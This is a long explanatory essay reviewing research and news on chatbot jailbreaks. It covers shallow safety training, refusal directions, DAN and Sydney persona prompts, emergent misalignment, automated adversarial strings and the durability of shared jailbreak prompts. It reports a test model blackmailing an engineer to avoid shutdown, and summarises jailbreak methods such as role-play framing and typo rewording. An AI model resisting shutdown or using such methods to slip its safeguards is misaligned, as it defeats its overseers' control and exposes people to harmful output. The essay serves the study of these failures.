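Further training might help by teaching the chatbot to refuse even after it has begun to agree. Suppose that, in this example, an agreeable opening then led to forbidden information only 10 per cent of the time. The role-play prompt would still produce 600 agreeable openings, but only 60 people would get an answer.

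Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, which made it more resistant to several kinds of attack. Ordinary training data lacks such examples because people writing example answers don't naturally start to explain a crime and then refuse. Training from ratings doesn't supply them either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening and so is rarely marked down for what comes next.

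*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added a more mathematical reason why nearly all the learning in safety training goes into the opening of a refusal. Training changes a model most where its prediction is uncertain or wrong. After the words "I cannot", even a model without safety training predicts the rest of a refusal with some confidence, so the later words give the training little to correct. The proof assumes that the probability the model assigns to each next word rises almost to 1. In the paper's measurements of two Llama models, this probability rose sharply after the first few words but levelled off at around a half, so the real effect is weaker than in the proof.

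Shallow training explains several events that the press reported separately. The researchers who automated jailbreaking in July 2023 searched for strings of characters that made a chatbot likely to begin its answer agreeably, and they didn't need to target the rest of the answer. Shallow training may also be why repeating a request sometimes worked for The Intercept, since an answer occasionally begins in an unusual way by chance.

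### Newer models

Some newer safety training methods affect more of the answer than its opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training a model in stages, which made its overall tendency to avoid unsafe words about three times as strong as standard training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, the tendency was still 2.7 times as strong. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess the conversation before it decides how to respond, so that most of the training's effect falls on the assessment instead of on an opening apology. Both papers treat shallow safety training as the norm and try to improve on it.

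Deeper training could also build on a signal already present in the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although the researchers could read it well only when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model seems to detect that the answer is harmful without having learned to stop.

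Depth alone may not be enough, however. Lyu and colleagues point out that models tend to continue in the same vein throughout an answer, not just at the start. In their tests, a short harmful passage could lead a model to produce more harmful text even after a long stretch of refusal. They argue that developers should train models to recover at any point.

Reasoning models do not seem to have escaped the problem, even though they write out their thinking before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open ones, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple detector on each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the detector ranked them correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The word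 the model had just written barely helped to predict whether it would refuse.

The thinking that followed seldom changed the outcome. Once a fifth of it was written, new continuations from the same point nearly always ended the same way. Turning thinking off left the usual response unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. Where thinking did make a difference, three models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS refused more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

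This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI experiments on o1, in which longer reasoning made many attacks fail. But the models, attacks and training were all different, and Ri and colleagues chose particularly difficult test prompts. They also acknowledge that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, because some requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. Still, their results suggest that writing out reasoning doesn't by itself stop a model from deciding too soon.

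### Turning refusal up and down

If the decision to refuse happens so early, researchers should be able to find it inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a "refusal direction" in each one, using the same kind of subtraction that Zhao and colleagues later used to separate refusal from harm.

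When the researchers erased this one feature from a model's internal state, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests and otherwise worked much as before. When they added the feature, the model refused harmless requests too. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

People typing into ChatGPT could not edit its internal state. But Arditi and colleagues also found that the automatically generated strings of 2023, which looked like nonsense, weakened the same feature while the model read the prompt. Adding such a string to a prompt could therefore have roughly the same effect as the researchers' direct edits to the model's internal state.

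Liu's "tacked-on" fits this evidence well, because the models kept their hazardous abilities and a small change was enough to uncover them. But the evidence doesn't show that safety training adds only a switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of prompts that a model might decline, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Each group had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. With the safety direction erased, models still declined 30 to 50 per cent of the requests they had other reasons to decline, such as missing information. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites further work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

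The directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Turning up any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes from such research that finding a part of the model that controls refusal "does not show that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter".

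This discovery is disappointing for anyone hoping to repair a chatbot the way one repairs a program. Researchers had found the place that controls refusal, but the control worked well and was not the source of the fault. A developer who turned it up would get a chatbot that warned people against harmless activities such as yoga.

### Fixing a bug and retraining a model

SQL injection, the attack on websites that gave prompt injection its name, exploits a real software bug. A programmer can find the line of code that pastes a visitor's text into a database command and rewrite it so that the database treats that text only as data. The site is then safe against that whole type of attack, including versions no attacker has thought of yet. The repair might break something else on the site, but the programmer can read the code to see what depends on the changed line.

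When users posted the first DAN prompt, OpenAI could see the prompt and the bad answer but no faulty line of code, because the behaviour came from billions of parameters acting together. Retraining on successful attacks, the remedy in the passage that Willison reproduced, shifts a great many parameters slightly. Nobody can tell from the new values which other prompts the change covers, so the developer has to test the model to find out.

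Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including ones that worked on GPT-4. So retraining can block an entire family of jailbreaks. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other method still worked.

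OpenAI had reported a similar side effect before DAN became known. In its launch post, quoted by VentureBeat, it explained that training ChatGPT to be more cautious about facts made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Although Gaumond and Wittes wrote of lines of code, they suspected that the measures against bigotry had the same effect, so they tested ChatGPT on the history of the Holocaust.

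Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured the trade-off by giving different kinds of safety training to the same models, which had none to begin with. One method had the model imitate good answers, another had it imitate answers that first reasoned about whether the request was safe, and a third taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones. They then tested the models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that worked and of harmless requests that the model refused, so lower is better in every column.

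| Safety training | Llama 3.1, jailbreaks | Llama 3.1, harmless requests | Gemma 2, jailbreaks | Gemma 2, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| Imitating answers | 47.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Imitating answers with reasoning | 45.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Learning from preferences | 21.8 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 31.6 |

Training Llama 3.1 by simple imitation made it only a little harder to jailbreak, and it refused more than half of the harmless requests. Training on preferences gave much better protection, but Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 each still refused about a third of the harmless requests. When the training included reasoning, Gemma 2 still handled harmless requests well, but more than a third of jailbreaks worked. The comparison isn't perfect, because the preference method needed a somewhat different set of examples, and the researchers counted refusals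 by searching for stock phrases.

Nguyen and colleagues also wanted a model whose safety behaviour they could correct through small, targeted edits, much as a programmer fixes a bug. They wanted the same model to refuse without depending on a few fragile components, and to be safe without losing general ability. No method they tried achieved all three.

### Training on the test

The most informative study of how far the effects of retraining carry over to new situations is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), though it isn't about jailbreaks. It describes attempts to stop an earlier model, Claude 4, from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model was acting as an agent with access to tools such as email, and it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, though nobody asked it to.

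The researchers first tried to correct the misbehaviour directly, as a programmer would fix a bug. They generated thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the training answers so that the model explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

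Training on cases like the test made the problem look nearly solved on that test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had received training of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect a problem that remains.

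A less direct approach worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, because the assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. About 3 million tokens of them improved the model's test results as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and this time the model also did better on the wider audit.

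Their diagnosis of the original fault resembles the second cause in *Jailbroken*. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training used ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but was not enough for an agent. Where the safety training had gaps, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Adding descriptions of tools to some of the training chats helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools.

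Patches can still be useful. Kutasov and colleagues say it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. By that standard, OpenAI was right to train ChatGPT against DAN. But the paper's results are a reason not to treat success against DAN as evidence about prompts that don't resemble it. The audits were possible because Anthropic had kept a separate set of tests that the training didn't imitate, and newspaper readers who heard that DAN no longer worked had no such tests.

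### Bounties and real filters

Treating jailbreaks as bugs did encourage the useful habit of reporting them to the company. In August 2023, Semafor quoted OpenAI's Lilian Weng as saying that the people attacking its model at DefCon were "helping us find mistakes in the model and we will incorporate that". A developer can't train against an attack it has never seen, and attacks from thousands of strangers cover more situations than one team could imagine. If uneven coverage is half of the problem, these reports address it directly, even when no single report leads to a lasting fix.

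Paying people to find jailbreaks is more difficult, and the bounty programme Pringle described did not cover them. OpenAI's explanation, reported by The Verge in April 2023, was that problems with what the model writes "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A company that pays for an ordinary software bug learns of a specific flaw it can fix, but a bounty on every successful jailbreak prompt would have left OpenAI paying for endless variations. OpenAI had the most to gain from calling jailbreaks bugs, yet it publicly rejected the comparison four months after ChatGPT's release. Pringle's opening line about bugs in the language model gave readers the opposite impression.

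OpenAI has since partly changed its position. In 2026 it opened a second bounty programme, for safety problems. The programme still excludes general jailbreaks, such as, in Infosecurity Magazine's examples, prompts that only produce rude language or information anyone could look up. But OpenAI will consider a flaw that leads directly to harm if a discrete step would fix it. It also runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks in GPT-5, where one successful jailbreak could matter a great deal.

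The filter picture was also right about some products. A separate filter seems to have removed one of Sydney's messages while Roose was reading it. Unlike safety training, a filter can be replaced or made stricter without changing how the chatbot writes, so it is more accurate to call such a fix a patch. But most modern filters are themselves trained models, and they have gaps too. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter less capable than the chatbot it guards will miss whatever it can't interpret. For example, a filter that couldn't decode Base64 would have let through GPT-4's coded answers. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, and developers have since built much stronger classifiers.

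## Did role-play prompts reveal a chatbot's true self?

Much of the coverage of DAN implied that the forbidden answers were the chatbot's real ones, rather than mistakes caused by a bug or a gap in a filter. The Washington Post introduced DAN as ChatGPT's "evil twin". In *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, Tangermann wrote in Futurism that a death threat turned the chatbot into "a force for evil". The people who wrote the prompts took a kinder view. Walker, DAN's creator, said he hadn't wanted to make ChatGPT evil, "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'" SessionGloomy, who wrote DAN 5.0, said such prompts were meant to bring out "the best version of ChatGPT".

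The analyst Ben Thompson described Sydney in similar terms after talking to Bing's chatbot for about two hours in February 2023. He wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that a user had to learn how to "unlock Sydney" and get round the rules that kept turning it back into Bing. He wanted the product to be "Sydney unleashed".

These descriptions mix three claims. The first is that the chatbot has a mind with its own wishes, which the rules suppress. If so, roughly the same self should appear regardless of who is asking or which prompt they use. The second is that the chatbot has honest answers that it has learned to withhold, an idea that suited people who saw the guardrails as censorship. In that case, jailbroken answers should be more accurate than ordinary ones. The third is that the chatbot has a bad character, which safety training covers up. Removing that training should then produce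 malice, even in reply to harmless questions.

### The assistant as one character among many

On a rival view, a model learns in pretraining to continue text by every sort of writer, so it can produce what a nurse, a pirate or a conspiracy theorist might say next. Later training teaches it to speak as one character, the helpful assistant. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued for this view in *Role play with large language models*, which Nature published in November 2023. They accepted that a jailbreak exposes something real, the model's ability to imitate the worst of the human behaviour it learned from. But they denied that the model has a voice of its own behind the characters.

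A LessWrong post of March 2023 gave the idea a more dramatic form, the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's video games. The Guardian described it to general readers. The post argued that training a chatbot to have a good quality makes the opposite quality easier to bring out, because once the training has conveyed the rules a character obeys, it takes very little to describe a character who breaks them. Fiction also has more loyal characters who turn out to be villains than villains who turn out to have been good all along, so the post predicted that a chatbot that slipped into the bad role would stay there.

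The evil twin in this theory is a by-product of describing the good character, and is no more the chatbot's true self than the good character is. The prediction that the twin would stay has not held up well. SessionGloomy complained that ChatGPT "snaps awake" and stops playing DAN if the user makes things too obvious, and Thompson found that a single web search tended to bring back the ordinary Bing.

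If chatbots play characters, the character that appears should depend heavily on the prompt and the conversation so far. Users should be able to get harmless eccentrics as well as villains, and none of these characters should have a fixed biography.

### Sydney, Venom, Fury and Riley

Thompson's own conversations fit that prediction better than they fit a single suppressed mind, because Bing's chatbot presented at least four candidates for its hidden self in one evening. When he asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite, it came up with one called Venom, then several more, including Fury. It also told him that it sometimes liked to be called Riley, and Riley said that Sydney felt constrained by the rules, while Riley had much more freedom.

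Thompson considered an explanation close to Shanahan's. The model had learned from the internet, so it might have taken on the persona of a familiar type of internet user, one who is "under-appreciated and over-achieving and constantly feels disrespected". He didn't know whether this was true.

DAN also seemed to long for freedom, but that longing suited the part the prompt had given it. It said it deeply wanted to become a real person and "make my own choices and decisions".

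Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and recorded the models' internal states. In those states, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant. Consultants and reviewers were most like it, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were least like it. The order was very similar in all three models.

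The researchers then gave the models fairly assistant-like roles and steered their internal states away from the assistant end. If the assistant were suppressing another mind, this should have helped release it. The models became more likely to stop identifying as AIs, but they took on many different identities. Playing an economist, Qwen wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Playing a debugger, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on non-human identities, while Llama was evenly split between human and non-human ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both began to write mystical, poetic prose.

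The theory that role-play prompts reveal a chatbot's hidden mind can't be used to predict what a jailbreak will bring out if its defenders say that mind might have many disguises.

Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had only been pretrained, this time towards the assistant. The models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about having a spiritual purpose. So the assistant seems to draw on characters that were already in the model before it had any safety training. This counts against the view that the villains come from the model itself and its helpfulness is a mask the company added later.

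### DAN's date for the singularity

Some users asked DAN when the singularity would come, meaning the point at which AI becomes too clever for humans to control. DAN answered 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045. It also told them that the CIA had killed President Kennedy.

ChatGPT could not have been hiding the date of the singularity, because nobody knows it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to pretend to know about current events, but a character who can "do anything" has little reason to admit ignorance. The role-play probably made the chatbot less honest in this case. SessionGloomy warned that DAN "hallucinates more frequently" than ordinary ChatGPT and would argue that the Earth was purple if asked.

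The idea that chatbots withheld answers is partly right. ChatGPT had the information to explain how to pick a lock when it declined to, and its cautious answers sometimes left out important history. A jailbreak can recover true information like this, but that doesn't show that a jailbroken chatbot is generally more truthful.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the quality of the answers that jailbreaks produced. Many earlier studies had counted a jailbreak as successful if the chatbot didn't refuse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one reported success against GPT-4, which involved translating requests into a little-used language, and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They then tried 37 methods on 313 forbidden requests, scoring each response on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the answer was. On GPT-4o,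 only two methods averaged more than half the maximum score.

A low score could mean the model was still partly refusing. To separate willingness from ability, the researchers tried the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answered forbidden requests without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak could only change how well it answered. They also tried the jailbreaks with GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse.

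Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy more exactly. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the researchers used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They instructed or trained models to refuse these questions and then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. They counted only the answers that got past the refusal and calculated the share of accuracy lost:

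jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94 per cent of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut this by about 91 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the answers it gave were right. The largest drop in any of the tests was 92 per cent. But some methods barely reduced accuracy, including retraining the model to answer again and filling the prompt with examples of answered questions.

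That range matters for the true-self theory. If breaking a refusal let out a more honest speaker, accuracy should have gone up, and if it let out a stupider one, every method should have lowered accuracy. The loss seems to depend on how much the method complicates the task. The two studies got different results for one method, in which another AI repeatedly rewrites the prompt. It was among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' tests but reduced accuracy in mathematics the most in the other study, perhaps because a change to the prompt can ruin a calculation and still allow a useful answer to an open question.

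Jailbreaks have since come to reduce accuracy less in strong models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its usual accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at full effort, lost 7.7 per cent. Opus lost only 2 per cent under the attack that best evaded Anthropic's filters. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size among three versions of Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more text reduced accuracy more, which fits the idea that models lose accuracy because they have more to process.

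So developers can no longer safely assume that a jailbroken answer is a bad one, and Zhu and colleagues advise them not to. But even the best attacks only brought Opus close to its accuracy without a jailbreak, and there was no sign that they had revealed a better-informed self.

### Malicious answers after training on insecure code

The claim that safety training covers up a bad character has more evidence behind it, mostly from an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They posted their study in February 2025, and Nature published it in January 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

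The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should rule the world. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

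This looks much more like a hidden villain than DAN does, because nobody had asked this model to be wicked, whereas Walker had asked for a character who ignored the rules. The change also lasted, unlike the effect of a jailbreak prompt.

Two comparisons make it harder to believe that safety training hides a malicious self. Betley and colleagues tested models they had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. If safety training did hide malice, these models should have been the most malicious, but they gave malicious answers to harmless questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code. The insecure-code model, though more malicious, refused a request for a napalm recipe. Owain Evans, who leads the group behind the study, called this difference between the models an "important distinction" in remarks Futurism quoted in 2025.

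In the other comparison, the training presented the insecure code as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study that summarises the experiment, reports that the effect did not appear in that case. If insecure code had just weakened the safety training, its stated purpose should have made little difference. The result fits better with the model learning what sort of character writes such answers, since a teacher might show students a flaw, but someone who slips it into a stranger's program without saying so is careless or malicious.

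### A villain learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, which often correspond to ideas a person can recognise. They found the features that became more active after training on insecure code or bad advice, then turned each of the leading candidates up or down to see its effect.

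The researchers called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. In text from the internet, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers had built their tool from the model's pretraining, so the feature was probably there before OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be an assistant.

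OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that in the version of GPT-4o trained for ChatGPT, the feature was most active on jailbreaks that ask for an abnormal persona, "such as the 'Do Anything Now' jailbreak". When a persona jailbreak was paired with an ordinary prompt, the feature was more active on the jailbreak 96 per cent of the time. Its activity also distinguished persona jailbreaks from other kinds 93 per cent of the time. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad advice mentioned "DAN" or a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

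Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them bad. Training on harmful answers then strengthens whichever character makes those answers more likely, along with that character's other habits. In support, they found that artificially strengthening the toxic persona in the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, made it better at predicting that advice.

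The villain character is also surprisingly easy to remove. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of sound health advice, unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. These results fit a change of character better than the exposure of a true self, though some kinds of bad behaviour did not disappear completely on a broader test.

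OpenAI had another version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse harmful requests. If refusal training were hiding a bad character, this "helpful-only" model should have been malicious on all kinds of questions. Its misalignment score was 7 per cent, and the bad answers came from a few narrow areas. About half of them suggested suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. This is some evidence of a hidden bad character, but it doesn't clearly show what the model would be like without training, because OpenAI had also trained this version to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. The researchers think that this training probably caused the behaviour.

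Helpful-only models also provide a rough test of the Waluigi effect. If training a model to be good made its opposite easier to bring out, models without safety training should have been harder to turn bad. When the researchers trained both kinds on examples of bad advice, the models became misaligned to a similar degree. When the researchers used rewards instead, the helpful-only models became more misaligned. This second result is the reverse of what the post predicted, though the post was about conversations and these experiments changed the models' parameters.

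Later work suggests there are several villains. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models. In the strongest case, turning up a single feature made 62 per cent of an otherwise well-behaved model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful training. In another model, the three strongest features produced quite different characters. One made megalomaniac declarations, one laid down rules about how men and women should behave, and one wrote like an agitator addressing a crowd.

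Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them malicious, but training them on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Apparently, a model learns the villain character from the stories, and something about the format or phrasing of the answers leads the assistant to adopt it.

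OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some features, many of them related to answering questions and giving advice, had become less active in the misaligned models. Turning them back up restored good behaviour. But turning many of the same features down in the original model produced little malice. If the helpful assistant were only a cover for a malicious character, weakening the assistant should have been enough to expose that character, but in these tests the malicious character generally had to be strengthened too.

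### How Sydney might have appeared

Most of these experiments changed a model's parameters or internal state, but Roose only talked to Bing's chatbot. Lu and colleagues showed how conversation alone can change a model's persona.

The researchers had other AI systems play the user in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns and measured how assistant-like each reply was. The models stayed close to the assistant role when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. Roose's questions about a shadow self closely resembled those demands.

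The topic of a conversation seems to have mattered more than its length, since long conversations about code caused little drift. Microsoft had suspected length in Roose's case. The user's latest message predicted how assistant-like the reply would be much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. This also counts against the idea that a bad character tends to stay once it appears. However, these were later, open models, and Bing's chatbot may have behaved differently.

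A model could move away from its assistant persona without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role and then asked it an unrelated harmful question. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon. When it stayed close to the assistant persona, it very rarely gave harmful answers.

Role-play jailbreaks got harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the same questions without a role got them at most 4.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then set a minimum for how assistant-like a model's internal state could be, and whenever the state fell below it, they added just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back. This cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without making the models worse at mathematics, general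 knowledge or following instructions. The remaining harmful answers show that a model can stay fairly close to its usual character and still be jailbroken.

### "The Monster Inside ChatGPT"

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal used that headline for an opinion article about emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine billed its article as an explanation of how ordinary-looking data could open the door to "AI's dark side". It quoted Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, who worried that it was so easy to activate a "deeper, darker side".

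The image fits the insecure-code result better than it fitted DAN. Nobody asked for the malice, it appeared in answers to harmless questions, and it came partly from something the model already contained. But GPT-4o needed thousands of bad examples to become malicious, and even then most of its answers were not. This fits less well with the word "inside", which suggests that the monster was there all along and the friendly chatbot was only a front. The assistant also draws on helpful characters that seem to come from pretraining too, so they are as much "inside" the model as the villains are.

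Buyl also made a more defensible claim. "Deep down," he told Quanta Magazine, "the model appears capable of exhibiting any behavior we may be interested in." That includes patient teaching as well as villainy. Quanta concluded that AI seems to separate good from bad but "just doesn't seem to have a preference". This goes slightly too far, because GPT-4o tended very strongly to behave well after its usual training, and changing that took more training or a deliberate prompt.

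The headline writers of 2023 were right that ChatGPT could produce a nasty character, and that a prompt of a few sentences was sometimes enough. But they had no good reason to call that character ChatGPT's real self, because Walker had written the part and other users rewrote it several times within a few months.

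## Were reporters right that jailbreaks could not be stopped?

Walker and the others kept rewriting DAN because OpenAI seemed to keep blocking it. Much of the coverage in early 2023 described jailbreaking as an arms race in which users found a trick, the company blocked it and users found another. Futurism expected an update to block DAN for good. In July, reporters added the gloomier claim that jailbreaks came from a flaw nobody knew how to fix.

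The two messages often appeared in the same article. In The New York Times, Cade Metz wrote that companies could block the specific strings of characters that Carnegie Mellon researchers had found, but nobody knew how to prevent all attacks of this kind. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told him there was "no obvious solution". The WIRED story excerpted in beSpacific's *New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* reported that companies had already tweaked their chatbots "over and over", and quoted Kolter as saying, "There's no way that we know of to patch this."

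Both messages can be true, since a company might block every prompt it has seen and still face endless new ones. But they encourage opposite conclusions about whether defence is worthwhile. To judge which conclusion was right, readers would have needed to know how long a typical prompt kept working and how hard it was to find the next one.

### What the Carnegie Mellon attack achieved

The more pessimistic message was based mainly on one paper. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that a single string generated by software could work on many requests. On requests not used in the software's search, the string for the open model Vicuna worked 98 per cent of the time, and the one for Llama 2 worked 84 per cent.

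Strings found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots, and Metz wrote that anyone could use the method to get "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information" from "any of the leading chatbots". The paper's results varied much more than this suggests. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each model answered when the researchers added no string, one string, or up to four strings in separate attempts. In the last case, a request counted as answered if any of the strings worked.

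| Model | Plain request | One string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Metz was right that the strings got something harmful out of every company's model. But Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests, and GPT-4 refused more than half of them even after the researchers tried four strings. PaLM 2's figures are a little inflated compared with the other models', because the researchers checked eight of its answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

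Claude 2's low figure doesn't prove that it had strong defences. Zou and colleagues suspected that the strings were effective on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so a string that worked on one was likely to work on the other. Claude 2 may have been a poor match for Vicuna. A patient attacker would also have succeeded more often than the table shows. The researchers got Claude 2 to answer one request by playing a word game with it first, and when one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of those requests succeeded.

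Kolter also told Metz that attackers could quickly produce an unlimited supply of such strings. But two of his co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, later co-wrote a paper that was less favorable to automated attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) called them slow and expensive and said that experts writing prompts by hand routinely did better. The 2023 method needed 256,000 trials (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short string.

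Metz also pointed out that image recognition systems had a similar weakness, which almost ten years of research had failed to cure. This comparison needed more explanation. Zou and colleagues wrote that defences for image systems existed, but almost nobody used them because they took too much computing, made the systems noticeably worse at ordinary images and usually stopped only a narrow type of attack. A useful defence for chatbots would have to take little computing, rarely make them refuse harmless requests and stop attacks its designers had not thought of.

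### How long the early prompts lasted

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other websites between December 2022 and December 2023. It tested 55 of these, from the 11 main families, on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
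|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as they had in March, which is evidence against the idea that companies soon blocked each trick. But some of the prompts were probably written for the June version, and the ChatGPT website may have changed faster than these fixed versions did. OpenAI seems to have stopped the first DAN prompt within days, but it apparently took several months to stop many others.

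According to the paper's summary, one highly effective prompt "persisted online for over 240 days". That is how long the prompt had been available on the web, not how long OpenAI took to fix the problem.

By November, the average jailbreak had become much less effective than simply asking. Plain questions had a high success rate because many were about subjects GPT-3.5 often answered freely, such as legal advice and political lobbying. The new version also refused to answer what 1 + 1 was when the question was put inside one of the old jailbreak prompts. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that reacted to the wording of known jailbreaks, regardless of the question.

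Small changes to the wording got around part of this defence. When Shen and colleagues added typos to a tenth of the words, the most effective prompt's success rate rose from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. The average prompt's success rate recovered to 38.8 per cent at most. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original prompt.

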